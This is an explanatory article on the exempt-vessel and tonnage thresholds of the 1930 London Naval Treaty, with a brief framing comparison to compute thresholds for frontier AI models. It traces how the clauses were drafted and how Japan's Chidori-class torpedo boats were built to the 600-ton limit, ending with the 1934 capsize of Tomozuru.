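# Exempt vessels and definitional thresholds in the 1930 London Naval Treaty, compared with thresholds for frontier AI models

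## What the 1930 treaty limited and how it counted ships

Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the London Naval Treaty on 22 April 1930. It capped the total weight of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the British, American and Japanese navies could each have. Article 8 exempted certain small, slow or non-fighting ships from those totals, so a navy could build any number of them. Legislators now set similar thresholds for advanced AI models, for instance on the amount of computing used in training, and impose heavier duties on models that cross them. The effect of the naval thresholds depended on the treaty's rules for classifying and weighing ships, which came from an earlier agreement.

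### What the Washington Treaty left open

In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, brought the same five powers to a conference in Washington. He proposed to stop all construction of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest gun-armed warships) and to limit every other type along similar lines. He largely succeeded on capital ships. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, the treaty of February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also limited total aircraft carrier tonnage, from 135,000 tons for each of the two largest navies down to 60,000 each for France and Italy.

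The plan failed for smaller warships. No cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre (the width of the bore), but a navy could own any number of cruisers. Destroyers and submarines had no limits at all. The New Zealand delegate's official report, which the National Library of New Zealand has put online, attributes the failure to a dispute over submarines, which Britain wanted to abolish. When the other powers refused, the British delegates would not accept a limit on any vessel useful for hunting submarines. They cited the war, when Britain had needed at least three thousand craft to deal with an average of only nine or ten German submarines operating near its coast at a time. Naval Gazing gives a compatible explanation that puts more weight on cruisers. Britain believed it needed 70 of them to police its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese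 wanted, and so refused a cap.

Shipyards turned to the types of ship that had no total limit. Early in 1931 A. V. Alexander, First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister responsible for the British navy), gave Parliament a table of ships completed since the start of 1924 that he expected to exist at the end of 1932. The table, printed in *Naval Armaments* in Hansard, the official record of debates, covers all five navies. It adds up to 2 battleships, 74 cruisers, 167 destroyers and flotilla leaders (large destroyers), and 208 submarines. A few of the Italian ships were still uncertain, and the table does not show how many of the smaller vessels the navies would have built anyway.

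A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to extend the limits and failed. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Hall, 1982), places the lowest point of Anglo-American relations in this period just after that conference. The next attempt, the London conference of 1930, produced a treaty that prolonged the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and set numerical limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for three of the five powers.

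The London treaty also fixed a gap in the definition of an aircraft carrier. The Washington negotiators had defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one was not legally a carrier and did not count against the carrier allowance. Article 3 of the London treaty replaced this with a definition that applied to a carrier "whatever its displacement" (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The treaty thus removed the lower size limit for carriers while creating one for other warships.

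### Standard displacement

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. It changes with every ton of oil or shells loaded, so a limit in tons means little until the parties agree on what the ship is carrying when they weigh it. The Washington negotiators agreed on a measure they called standard displacement. The official print at the National Library of New Zealand defines it as the displacement of the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". This includes ammunition, stores, provisions and the crew's fresh water, but excludes fuel and reserve feed water for the boilers.

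Article 6 of the London treaty applied this rule to every surface warship of the signatories. Submarines had a similar rule, which also excluded lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water. The ton was the long ton of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kg).

Naval Gazing explains that the treaty left fuel out of a ship's tonnage because American warships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, a 1,500-ton American ship carrying 500 tons of fuel would have had 1,000 tons left for hull, engines and guns, while an Italian ship of the same tonnage carrying 200 tons of fuel would have had 1,300 (the fuel figures are invented). With fuel excluded, both had the full 1,500. The American ship still needed a hull large enough to hold its fuel tanks, so the rule reduced the disadvantage without removing it. The explanation is plausible,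 but Naval Gazing cites no conference record for it.

Under the rule, the official figure understated a ship's weight at sea. A vessel of 600 tons standard displacement weighed more than 600 tons with fuel aboard. Sir Cyril Cobb, a member of Parliament, remarked in Hansard (1929) that the new method would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of pre-war ships.

The definition also left room for judgement because it did not fix the quantity of food and stores a ship "ready for sea" should carry. Commander Bellairs, another member, asked in Hansard (1931) how long the provisions were meant to last and whether all the powers assumed the same period. On another occasion he asked Alexander how far the signatories' figures for a 10,000-ton ship might differ. Alexander replied that crew, provisions, ammunition and equipment together came to about 8 to 10 per cent of standard displacement, so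 any disagreement over what to include had to be much smaller than that. He said he had "no anxiety" about misuse.

He was too confident if Naval Gazing is right that the Japanese cruisers of the Mogami class were probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. In a comment under the post, the blogger guesses that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent by reporting a false draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). The treaty did not provide for inspections. Under Article 10, each government reported on its own ships, giving the others each ship's type, standard displacement, main dimensions and the calibre of its largest gun within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion. Governments did not have to report these details for exempt vessels.

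### Cruisers, destroyers and the quotas

Part III of the treaty set the quotas, and Article 15 defined the ship categories to which they applied. A cruiser was any surface warship, other than a capital ship or a carrier, that displaced more than 1,850 tons or had a gun above 5.1 inches. Either feature was enough, so a 1,000-ton ship with a single 6-inch gun counted as a cruiser. A destroyer was a surface warship with neither feature. The treaty divided cruisers by armament into sub-category (a), with guns above 6.1 inches, and sub-category (b), with guns of 6.1 inches or less, usually called heavy and light cruisers.

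Article 15 classifies every surface warship below the rank of capital ship or carrier as a cruiser if it exceeds either of two thresholds and as a destroyer if it exceeds neither. It does not mention torpedoes, speed or intended role, and it sets no minimum size, so the definitions cover even a harbour patrol boat. Under these definitions alone, a 300-ton minesweeper would have used up 300 tons of a navy's destroyer quota, and a slow gunboat of 1,900 tons would have used up cruiser tonnage. Article 14 prevents this by excluding "all vessels exempt from limitation under Article 8" from the quotas, so Article 8 sets the lower boundary of the destroyer category. Article 14 also refers to a separate arrangement for certain named existing ships, the special vessels.

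The quotas applied to completed ships, and each navy had to be within them on 31 December 1936.

| Category (tons of standard displacement) | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cruisers (a), guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers (b), guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
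| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Sum of the four quotas | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

The bottom row only adds up the categories, because the treaty set no overall ceiling. A navy could transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the quota for the category receiving it. The treaty limited heavy cruisers by number as well as tonnage, allowing eighteen for the United States, fifteen for the British Commonwealth and twelve for Japan. No more than 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage could go into ships of over 1,500 tons, which for Japan meant 16,880 tons, or about ten large destroyers.

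The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records that the Japanese cabinet resolved in November 1929 to demand 70 per cent of the American tonnage, both in heavy cruisers and in the smaller warships as a whole, and to keep Japan's 78,000 tons of submarines. The treaty gave Japan 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, just under 70 per cent overall, and a submarine quota equal to the American one but a third below what it had asked to keep. The chief of the naval general staff tried to get the Emperor to block the treaty.

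Exempt vessels appealed to a navy that thought its quota too small, because they used none of it. If twenty 600-ton ships, 12,000 tons in all, had counted against Japan's destroyer quota, they would have taken up 11 per cent of it, as much as eight 1,500-ton destroyers.

### Which navies the treaty bound

All five powers signed the treaty, but only three accepted the quotas in Part III. Its opening words name only the American, British and Japanese heads of state, who agreed on the quotas "as between themselves". The list of exemptions in Article 8 and the rule on standard displacement are both in Part II, which was common to all five powers. France and Italy had therefore accepted, on paper, exemptions from limits that did not apply to them. Article 24 referred to a later agreement that would bring them into Part III and fix their obligations.

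Under the same article, the treaty took effect for the three quota powers once all of them, including each British Commonwealth member that had signed, had deposited their ratifications. Most did so on 27 October 1930. The Irish Free State deposited its ratification on 31 December, and the Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, told the House of Commons that this had brought the treaty into force. For France and Italy, Part II would apply only once they ratified.

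The records conflict on whether France and Italy ever ratified the treaty. UK Parliament's *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, an entry in a treaty database, lists a ratification by each of them on 6 November 1936. But a procès-verbal, or formal diplomatic record, that the signatories drew up in London the same day contradicts this. It invited other countries to accept Part IV of the treaty, the rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships. Poland later joined, and its official journal printed the text in three languages as Dziennik Ustaw's *Protokół dotyczący przepisów o akcji wojennej łodzi podwodnych*. In the preamble, the governments recorded that the 1930 treaty "has not been ratified by all the signatories" and that France and Italy had confirmed their acceptance of the submarine rules. The French and Italian ambassadors both signed the document.

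The American government had understood the position the same way that spring. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Atherton)*, a telegram of 28 March, Hull (1936) named only the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan as expressly committed to the submarine rules under the treaty. Most likely, France and Italy never ratified the treaty as a whole, and the database has entered their acceptance of Part IV under the wrong heading. Even if the entry were correct, Article 8 would have bound them for less than eight weeks, because all of Part II except some rules on scrapping carriers expired on 31 December 1936.

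The absence of France and Italy worried the others, Britain above all. Alexander's figures early in 1931 showed about 46,000 tons of warships under construction for the British Commonwealth and about 100,000 tons each for France and Italy. He objected, reasonably, that one year's building means little without the number of older ships still fit for service. Article 21 of the treaty provided for this situation. If any of the three quota powers judged that an outside power's new ships materially affected its security, it could raise its own quota after notifying the other two and giving its reasons. The other two could then raise theirs in proportion.

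British diplomats were holding informal talks in Paris and Rome, and Alexander told the House that the government was doing its best to get France and Italy "to adhere to the principles of limitation". French and Italian designers at the start of the decade therefore had no legal duty to keep a small warship below 600 tons, but they had reason to think a quota might come. Their governments had already signed the article defining which ships would count against it.

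## The three exemptions in Article 8

Article 8 describes three kinds of ship that a navy could build without limit. Clause (a) uses size alone. Clause (b) combines a size range with four forbidden characteristics, and clause (c) combines the ship's purpose with nine forbidden characteristics and has no size limit. An opening phrase makes all three "subject to any special agreements which may submit them to limitation", so governments could still agree to limit these ships later.

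### What each clause requires

Clause (a) exempts every surface combatant of 600 tons standard displacement or less. It sets no limit on such a ship's speed, guns, torpedoes or mines.

Clause (b) covers surface combatants of more than 600 and up to 2,000 tons. A ship in this range loses its exemption if it mounts a gun above 6.1 inches, mounts more than four guns above 3 inches, can launch torpedoes, or has a design speed above 20 knots. Guns of 3 inches or less do not count towards the four, so the clause did not limit light anti-aircraft guns. The 6.1-inch ceiling is higher than the 5.1 inches that Article 15 allowed a destroyer, so a slow exempt sloop could legally carry heavier guns than a destroyer of the same size.

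Clause (c) exempts ships "not specifically built as fighting ships" that the navy uses on fleet duties, as troop transports or in some other non-fighting role. It repeats the four conditions of clause (b) and adds five on armour, mines and aircraft. It sets no tonnage limit, so a tug or a 20,000-ton tanker could qualify.

| | Clause (a) | Clause (b) | Clause (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement | up to 600 tons | over 600 and up to 2,000 tons | no limit |
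| Purpose | combatant | combatant | neither built nor employed as a fighting ship |
| Largest gun | no limit | 6.1 inches | 6.1 inches |
| Guns above 3 inches | no limit | four | four |
| Torpedoes | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Design speed | no limit | 20 knots | 20 knots |
| Armour plate | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Equipment for laying mines | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Equipment for landing aircraft on board | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
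| Aircraft catapults | no limit | no limit | one on the centre line; unclear for a pair on the sides |
| Aircraft operated at sea | no limit | no limit | three, if the ship can launch them |

The entry on catapults is unclear because the treaty's wording is ambiguous. After forbidding more than one catapult on the centre line, the treaty adds "or two, one on each broadside", which could mean either that a pair is also forbidden or that a pair is the most a ship may have. The NavWeaps text sets the last two conditions apart from the other seven, as if they described further kinds of exempt vessel, but they make sense only as part of clause (c).

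Clause (b) does not mention armour, mines or aircraft, so a 2,000-ton sloop could have all three. The omission of mines, at least, looks deliberate. Article 12 allowed Japan to replace two old minelayers with new ones of up to 5,000 tons, and required the new ships to match clause (b) in everything but size. No minelayer could have met that requirement if clause (b) had ruled out minelaying.

The treaty's new definition of an aircraft carrier probably limited the freedom to carry aircraft under clause (b) of Article 8. The definition had no minimum size, so a 1,900-ton carrier could meet both it and the conditions of clause (b). The treaty does not specify which takes priority, but the definition probably does, because the powers had rewritten it to include small carriers.

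The extra conditions in clause (c) make up for its lack of a size limit. Without them, a navy could have built a large armoured ship full of aircraft or mines and called it a transport. Below 2,000 tons the clause makes no practical difference, because any ship that meets its nine conditions also meets the four in clause (b) and would be exempt whether or not it was a combatant.

### Design, equipment and purpose

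The conditions use different verbs, and the differences affect what a navy could prepare in peacetime for use in war.

The gun limits in clause (b) apply only to guns that a ship *mounts*. A shipyard could strengthen the deck for six guns and leave room for their ammunition, and the ship would still satisfy the clause as long as it mounted only four. The torpedo rule is stricter because it excludes ships "designed or fitted" to launch torpedoes. "Fitted" covers tubes added to a finished ship, while "designed" also excludes a ship whose plans provide for tubes that the navy has not yet installed.

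The speed rule applies only to a ship's design speed. A ship designed for 20 knots that reached 20.5 on its trials still complied. The treaty does not specify how heavily loaded a ship should be at its design speed, though a lightly loaded ship is faster. It also does not require trials. As a rule of thumb, the engine power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed, so 21 knots takes about 16 per cent more power than 20. Engines with a modest reserve could supply much of that extra power. The text also does not settle what happens if a navy later puts more powerful engines into an old hull.

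Clause (c) sets conditions on both the ship's origin and its current use. An old cruiser converted into a supply ship failed on origin, however harmless it had become, while a merchant ship bought as a transport met both conditions. A ship built as a tender but designed for easy conversion into something else is harder to classify. The word "specifically" suggests that a secondary military purpose would not disqualify it, but the treaty names no body to decide, so the government building the ship made the judgement in the first instance.

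Under Article 12, a new ship built for the same purposes as the listed special vessels, which included tenders, minelayers and transports, had to qualify for exemption under Article 8 or count in the combat category that matched its characteristics. A 9,000-ton submarine tender designed for 22 knots would have failed clause (c) and, oddly, used up 9,000 tons of a navy's cruiser quota.

### Where the wording came from

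Much of Article 8 goes back to the failed Geneva conference of June 1927, where Britain, the United States and Japan each proposed a scheme. Hansard (1927) prints the British scheme as a table, which Lieutenant-Colonel Headlam supplied in answer to a question in the House of Commons. *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927), a review of world affairs in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, prints the American and Japanese schemes.

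The British scheme set limits for each type of ship. Torpedo boats could displace up to 400 tons and carry 3-inch guns. Sloops and minesweepers could reach 1,500 tons and river gunboats 750 tons, and all three could carry 5-inch guns but no torpedoes. Fleet auxiliaries such as fuel ships, tugs and transports could be any size if they had no torpedoes, no gun above 6 inches and a design speed of no more than 20 knots. The table describes a torpedo boat as "a small type of destroyer lacking in sea keeping qualities", which suggests that Britain was willing to treat such boats separately because they could not stay at sea in bad weather and so were little use to a fleet on the open ocean.

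The Americans proposed limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, plus an exempt class for "vessels of limited combatant value". They left the definition of that class to later negotiation. But their destroyer class had a lower boundary, since it started at 600 tons and included only ships faster than 17 knots. (As printed, the upper boundary is "300 tons", an obvious misprint for 3,000, where the cruiser class began.)

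Japan wanted to freeze naval strength without counting certain ships. These included ships of up to 700 tons, as well as surface ships of any size that were no faster than 20 knots and had at most four guns above 3 inches and up to 6 inches, plus any number of smaller guns.

| | Britain, 1927 | United States, 1927 | Japan, 1927 | Article 8, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for the smallest ships | 400 tons (torpedo boats) | 600 tons | 700 tons | 600 tons |
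| Upper limit for slow warships | 1,500 tons (sloops) | 3,000 tons | none | 2,000 tons |
| Speed limit for slow ships | 20 knots (auxiliaries only) | 17 knots | 20 knots | 20 knots |
| Largest gun on slow ships | 5 inches (sloops), 6 inches (auxiliaries) | left open | 6 inches | 6.1 inches |
| Guns above 3 inches on slow ships | no rule | left open | four | four |
| Torpedoes on slow ships | forbidden | left open | no rule | forbidden |

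Clause (b) is close to the Japanese exclusion with the British ban on torpedoes added. The 600-ton limit in clause (a) matches the American figure, which lay between the other two. None of the three schemes has a 2,000-ton limit. That number may have been a compromise between Britain's 1,500 tons and the 3,000 implied by the American proposal, but this is a guess.

The American journal Proceedings called the Japanese provision on four 6-inch guns "mysterious" and linked it to a British proposal to restrict future cruisers to 6-inch guns. Britain had forty or more liners and other large merchant ships that could carry guns of that size, and they would be more useful in a war if cruisers carried nothing larger.

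A committee of experts began comparing the three schemes on 21 June. By the end of the month, according to Proceedings, it had agreed to limit destroyer leaders to 1,850 tons and count anything larger as a cruiser. The London treaty later used the same figure to separate destroyers from cruisers. Proceedings gives 1,000 tons for ordinary destroyers, but the Hokitika Guardian (1927), a New Zealand newspaper, reported 1,500 tons and 5-inch guns two weeks later. The committee more likely settled on 1,500 tons, because the 1930 treaty allowed a navy only a few destroyers above that size. Sun (Auckland)'s *Limiting Navies* (1927) adds that the delegates had agreed on guns and age limits for auxiliary craft but remained divided on cruisers.

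None of these press reports gives the committee's terms for exempt ships. The conference's own record is the place to look for them, and perhaps for the origin of the 2,000-ton limit. The U.S. Department of State's *Three-Power Conference at Geneva for the Limitation of Naval Armament* identifies that record as Senate Document No. 55 of 1928.

The London conference returned to the subject in 1930 and set up its own Committee of Experts on 6 February, according to *The First Committee*, a dispatch by the British government's wireless news service. The Auckland Star's *Categories of Ships* (1930) reported at the start of March that the experts had finished their report on exempt vessels and were making progress on special ships. If the communiqué in the Waikato Times' *Finalising Reports* (1930) reflects the order of events, Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on what a destroyer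 was until about 12 April, more than a month after the experts had worked out which small ships to exempt from that category.

This chronology undermines an uncited claim that the drafters wrote clause (b) around the Bougainville class, a group of French colonial sloops of just under 2,000 tons. France did not take part in the Geneva conference, where the conditions on guns, speed and torpedoes had already been drafted. The claim could still be true of the 2,000-ton ceiling, since France took part in the London conference and the limit suited its ships. The Indian sloop *Clive*, at 2,021 tons, and the Italian *Campania*, at 2,070, slightly exceeded the limit, so the treaty had to list them by name as special vessels. Without a French proposal or a minute of the discussion, the fit between the limit and the Bougainville class is suggestive at best.

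In March 1933 Britain proposed extending these exemptions to the rest of the world, in a general disarmament treaty it submitted to a League of Nations conference in Geneva. Annex II of the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933), titled "Exempt vessels", repeats Article 8 almost word for word, including all nine conditions under clause (c). Another annex would have based the tonnage figures of countries outside the Washington Treaty on published statistics from 1932, leaving out their exempt and special vessels. Those navies would therefore have started with their small ships uncounted, as the London powers had. The disarmament conference collapsed and the draft never became a treaty.

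The exemptions changed when Britain, the United States and France signed a new naval treaty in 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* includes a class of "minor war vessels" of more than 100 and up to 2,000 tons, with the same conditions on gun calibre, torpedoes and speed as in 1930. The new treaty dropped the four-gun rule and the special treatment of torpedo-armed ships between 100 and 600 tons, which could no longer belong to the most lightly regulated class of warship. The boundary mattered less under the 1936 treaty because it had no tonnage quotas.

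### No quota and no report

An exempt vessel did not count toward a navy's quota, so the navy did not have to scrap anything to make room for it. Article 9 applies the treaty's replacement rules to "vessels of war not exceeding 10,000 tons" without mentioning exempt ships. Read literally, this would have stopped a navy from replacing a sloop before it was 12 or 16 years old. It made no practical difference, because a navy could always build another sloop and keep the first. The British draft of 1933 fixed the wording by applying the rule only to a "vessel limited by this Convention".

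The second effect was that exempt vessels fell outside the reporting duty in Article 10. So did capital ships and aircraft carriers, but the Washington Treaty had reporting rules for those. Exempt vessels were therefore the only warships a government could build without telling the other signatories.

The missing figures would have been useful at the 600-ton line. Article 10 asked for a ship's length and beam (width) at the waterline and its mean draught, from which a foreign naval architect could estimate its weight. The calculation multiplies the three measurements and then reduces the result to allow for the hull's tapered shape. Since 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton, dividing by 35 gives the displacement. Take an invented torpedo boat 270 feet long, 26 feet wide and 6.5 feet deep below the waterline, whose hull fills 46 per cent of a box of those dimensions:

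270 × 26 × 6.5 × 0.46 ÷ 35 ≈ 600 tons

With a draught of 7 feet, the same hull would displace about 646 tons. The extra six inches would take it from the limit to well above it, and nobody had to disclose the draught of a ship that its builders called exempt.

Even full reports would have left most of clause (b) unchecked, because Article 10 did not require governments to report how many guns a ship had, whether it carried torpedo tubes or what speed it was designed for. Foreign observers could count guns and torpedo tubes from a photograph, but would have found it much harder to establish the design speed.

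During the London conference, Britain had proposed a better arrangement for at least some of these ships. Its memorandum of 7 February, summarised in the Poverty Bay Herald's *Naval Limitation* (1930), suggested that the treaty specify the auxiliaries that were not strictly part of a fleet's strength, and that each government publish a yearly list of those in service and under construction. Clause (c) specified the auxiliaries, but the treaty left out the yearly list.

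Other governments had some information about exempt vessels. A table of naval building programmes in Hansard, from the early 1930s, has rows for minesweepers and river gunboats, and one of its footnotes mentions "3 exempt class vessels" in a programme running to 1936–37. The British Parliament could evidently learn that another navy planned such ships, or publish Britain's own plans for them, without a treaty requiring it. But a government could know that a ship existed without knowing whether it weighed less than 600 tons.

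### Four invented ships

Four imaginary warships show how the clauses work together. All are surface combatants, so clause (c) cannot help them.

The first ship displaces 595 tons, carries torpedoes and two 4-inch guns, and has a speed of 30 knots. Clause (a) exempts it because of its size, regardless of its weapons and speed. The navy can build fifty such ships without using any quota or notifying anyone.

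The second is the same design at 605 tons. It is too large for clause (a), and its torpedoes and speed each disqualify it under clause (b). Under Article 15 it is a destroyer, since it exceeds neither cruiser threshold. All 605 tons count against the destroyer quota, not just the five above the limit, and the government has to report the ship.

Ten tons is a small difference for such a large change in legal status. Alexander put crew, provisions, ammunition and equipment at 8 to 10 per cent of a 10,000-ton ship. If the same proportion held for a 600-ton vessel, they would weigh 48 to 60 tons, so two navies that defined "ready for sea" differently could in good faith put the same ship on opposite sides of the limit.

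The third ship displaces 1,990 tons, mounts four 6-inch guns, has no torpedoes and is designed for 20 knots. It is at or just inside every limit in clause (b), since its guns are below 6.1 inches, it has no more than four of them, and its speed does not exceed 20 knots. It is therefore exempt, and would still be exempt with armour and a full load of mines.

The fourth ship is identical but designed for 21 knots, one knot too fast for the exemption. Article 15 makes it a cruiser because it exceeds 1,850 tons and its guns exceed 5.1 inches, either of which is enough. It would count as a light cruiser and take up 1,990 tons, or about 2 per cent of Japan's quota. A navy would have had little reason to use cruiser tonnage on a ship that other cruisers could easily catch.

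The designer of the fourth ship can reduce its speed to 20 knots and lose very little. Alternatively, at 1,840 tons and with 5-inch guns, the ship could keep its 21 knots and count as a destroyer, but it would be a poor one and would use up some of the small allowance for destroyers above 1,500 tons. The second ship would have to give up its torpedoes and slow to 20 knots to meet clause (b), which would defeat its purpose as a torpedo boat, so its designer has to remove five tons instead.

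## Torpedo boats and patrol craft built to the 600-ton limit

Japan, Italy, France, Britain and Germany designed small warships to fit the 600-ton limit in clause (a), which did not restrict weapons or engines. Japan fitted the most weapons, and one of its boats capsized sixteen days after completion.

### The Chidori class

The Japanese navy drew up its first building programme under the treaty in 1931. According to Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, a case study in a Japanese database of engineering failures, the navy's headquarters wanted two types of destroyer, one of 1,400 tons and one of 1,000 tons. The larger became the Hatsuharu class. Japan's quota left no room for the smaller type, so headquarters replaced it with an even smaller vessel that was exempt from the quota. These boats, the Chidori class, were meant to do the work of second-class destroyers in the seas near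 Japan.

The Japanese navy planned twenty torpedo boats and ordered the first four in the 1931 programme. If they had counted toward Japan's destroyer quota, the twenty boats, at 600 tons each, would have used about 11 per cent of it, as much as twelve of the abandoned 1,000-ton destroyers. The navy classed them as torpedo boats to distinguish them from destroyers, but only their weight determined whether the treaty exempted them.

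Headquarters asked for a 600-ton boat with a speed of 30 knots and a range of 3,000 nautical miles at 14 knots. It was to carry three 12.7 cm guns and four 53 cm torpedo tubes, roughly half the armament of a Fubuki-class destroyer, which was almost three times as heavy. *Tomozuru torpedo boats (1933–1934)*, an entry in the online warship reference Navypedia, puts the weapons at 22.7 per cent of the boat's displacement, or about 121 tons.

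The designers saved weight with light alloys, lighter engines and welded joints. But the boat carried its guns in destroyer-type turrets, and headquarters departments kept asking for more elaborate equipment. The designers also raised the sides of the hull to keep out the sea and gave the crew better quarters than older destroyers had. All this made the boat top-heavy. Kobayashi gives the design displacement as only 527 tons.

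The design was 73 tons below the limit, so the designers could have put 70 tons of ballast in the bottom of the hull and kept the exemption, though the boat would have been somewhat slower. The limit explains why the navy wanted a destroyer's weapons on so small a hull, but not why the boat had so little weight low down.

### Why weight carried high makes a ship less stable

A ship's weight acts downwards through its centre of gravity. The water pushes upwards through the centre of buoyancy, the centre of the underwater part of the hull. When the ship is upright, the two points lie on the same vertical line. When it heels, the underwater shape changes and the centre of buoyancy moves towards the lower side. The two forces then act along separate lines and together turn the ship back upright.

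Brown, in *Capsize and Stability*, writing as deputy chief naval architect in Britain's naval design service, measures this restoring effect as the ship's weight multiplied by the horizontal distance between the two lines. That distance is the righting lever. For angles up to about 10 degrees:

righting lever = GM × sin(angle of heel)

G is the centre of gravity and M is the metacentre, the point where the line of the upward force crosses the ship's centreline. M depends on the shape of the hull, so if a designer moves weight upwards without changing the hull, G rises, M does not, and the distance GM shrinks by the same amount. If G rises above M, the ship cannot float upright.

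Small changes add up quickly in a small ship. Raising a 10-ton gun by 3 metres in a 600-ton boat lifts the boat's centre of gravity by 10 × 3 ÷ 600 = 0.05 metres, or 5 cm.

*A Consideration on the Capsizing Accident of Torpedo Boat Tomozuru* (Kojima, 2021) gives the boat's displacement as 737 metric tons, with the metacentre (M) 4.03 metres above the keel and the centre of gravity (G) at 3.33 metres. The metacentric height (GM) was thus about 0.70 metres, which gives a righting lever of about 12 cm at 10 degrees of heel. If G had been 30 cm lower, the lever would have been about 17 cm, more than 40 per cent longer.

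The formula fails at larger angles, so naval architects plot the righting lever as a curve. The lever rises to a maximum and then falls to zero, and the ship capsizes if it heels past that angle. For *Tomozuru*, the maximum was 28 cm and the lever reached zero at 64 degrees. Brown reports that both measures mattered when a typhoon sank three American destroyers in December 1944. The destroyers that survived had larger maximum levers and could heel further before capsizing.

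### The capsize of Tomozuru

Builders of Japanese warships were supposed to weigh the steel, machinery and equipment during construction, but the Maizuru yard only discovered the true weight of the first boat, *Chidori*, after launching it in April 1933. It was 30 tons heavier than planned, and its centre of gravity was 30 cm too high. The yard reported that the boat was not stable enough, but the navy decided to deal with this after the trials.

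In trials that autumn, *Chidori* immediately rolled more than 30 degrees when it turned at 28 knots with its rudder at 15 degrees. The crew abandoned a sharper turn, with the rudder at 35 degrees, as too dangerous. After several other remedies had failed, the yard added bulges to the sides of the hull, which made the boat wider at the waterline and so raised its metacentre. *Chidori* then completed the 35-degree turn with a roll of 20 degrees. It also passed a two-day high-speed run and a test in strong winds on the Sea of Japan, and the navy accepted it in November 1933.

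The yard gave *Tomozuru* the same bulges and completed it on 24 February 1934. At 1 a.m. on 12 March, the boat left with *Chidori* and another sister ship to practise night attacks on the light cruiser *Tatsuta* near Sasebo. The weather worsened, and the navy called off the exercise at 3.25. On the way back, *Tomozuru* rolled so heavily that its radio fell off a desk and broke. The crew switched to signalling by lamp, but the signals stopped at 4.12.

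Searchers found the boat that afternoon, floating upside down. *Tatsuta* towed it to Sasebo while rescuers pumped in air and passed liquid food to the men trapped inside. Thirteen of the 113 crew survived. News of the accident reached New Zealand by noon the next day in a United Press Association report wrongly headlined *All Hands Lost*, when some of the crew were still alive inside the hull.

Admiral Kichisaburō Nomura led the inquiry, which reported on 2 April. It found that wind and waves had made the boat heel far over and that the boat had lacked the stability to recover. The navy ministry publicly named insufficient stability as the main cause.

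Kobayashi and Kojima disagree about how the boat was loaded. According to Kobayashi, it had a full load of torpedoes but little of the fuel and water that would have lowered its centre of gravity. He puts the centre of gravity more than 1.3 metres above the waterline and the angle of no return below 50 degrees. Kojima relies on a history of Japanese shipbuilding that describes the boat as loaded much as it had been for its trials. He puts the centre of gravity 1.1 metres above the waterline and the angle of no return at 64 degrees.

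Kojima also doubts that the inquiry's explanation is complete. *Chidori*, about 500 metres ahead, rolled as far as 39 degrees and survived. He calculated whether *Tomozuru* could have recovered from a roll of that size with the wind and waves from behind and to one side. The roll would have carried 8.0 units of energy, and the righting forces could have absorbed 9.7 before the boat turned over, so *Tomozuru* should have recovered.

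In dry dock, investigators had found the rudder turned to 32.5 degrees, much further than the 18 degrees reportedly needed to hold a straight course. Kojima infers that the boat broached, meaning that a wave from behind made the rudder ineffective and swung the boat round until it lay side-on to the sea. When he repeated the calculation with wind from the side, *Tomozuru* needed 8.6 units and had only 8.1. The force of the sudden turn could also have tipped it over. He therefore argues that the decision to run for Sasebo with the sea behind the boat deserves discussion too.

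Unlike the inquiry's finding, a broach would explain the rudder angle. The calculation is too close to prove that the boat broached, because the wind and wave figures are estimates and Kojima had to reconstruct the shape of the hull from drawings. Nor does it show that the design was sound, since the boat scored 0.483 on a stability index for which the navy afterwards required at least 1.0. Brown does not discuss the rudder and gives a simpler explanation, that an over-armed boat with a high centre of gravity and a large area exposed to the wind "just blew over".

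### The rebuilt boats and the Ōtori class

The navy rebuilt all four boats. It replaced the 12.7 cm guns with three lighter 12 cm guns, removed one of the two pairs of torpedo tubes and lowered the bridge by one level. According to Navypedia, the rebuild cut the weight of the armament by more than 60 tons and added 98 tons of ballast to the hull. The boats' speed fell from 30 knots to 28.

Navypedia dates the work to late 1936, which is probably too late. Other records show the first boats back in service by November 1934 and *Tomozuru* by May 1935, and Kobayashi dates the navy's whole programme of stability improvements to 1934 and 1935. Under that programme, the navy made a separate plan for each of its ships, not just the torpedo boats, and reconsidered every design then under construction.

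In a second accident, on 26 September 1935, a typhoon struck part of the Japanese fleet during manoeuvres and tore the bows off two destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yūgiri*. The cause this time was weak hulls. Kobayashi reports in *The 4th Fleet incident* that the navy did not finish strengthening its ships until the end of 1938.

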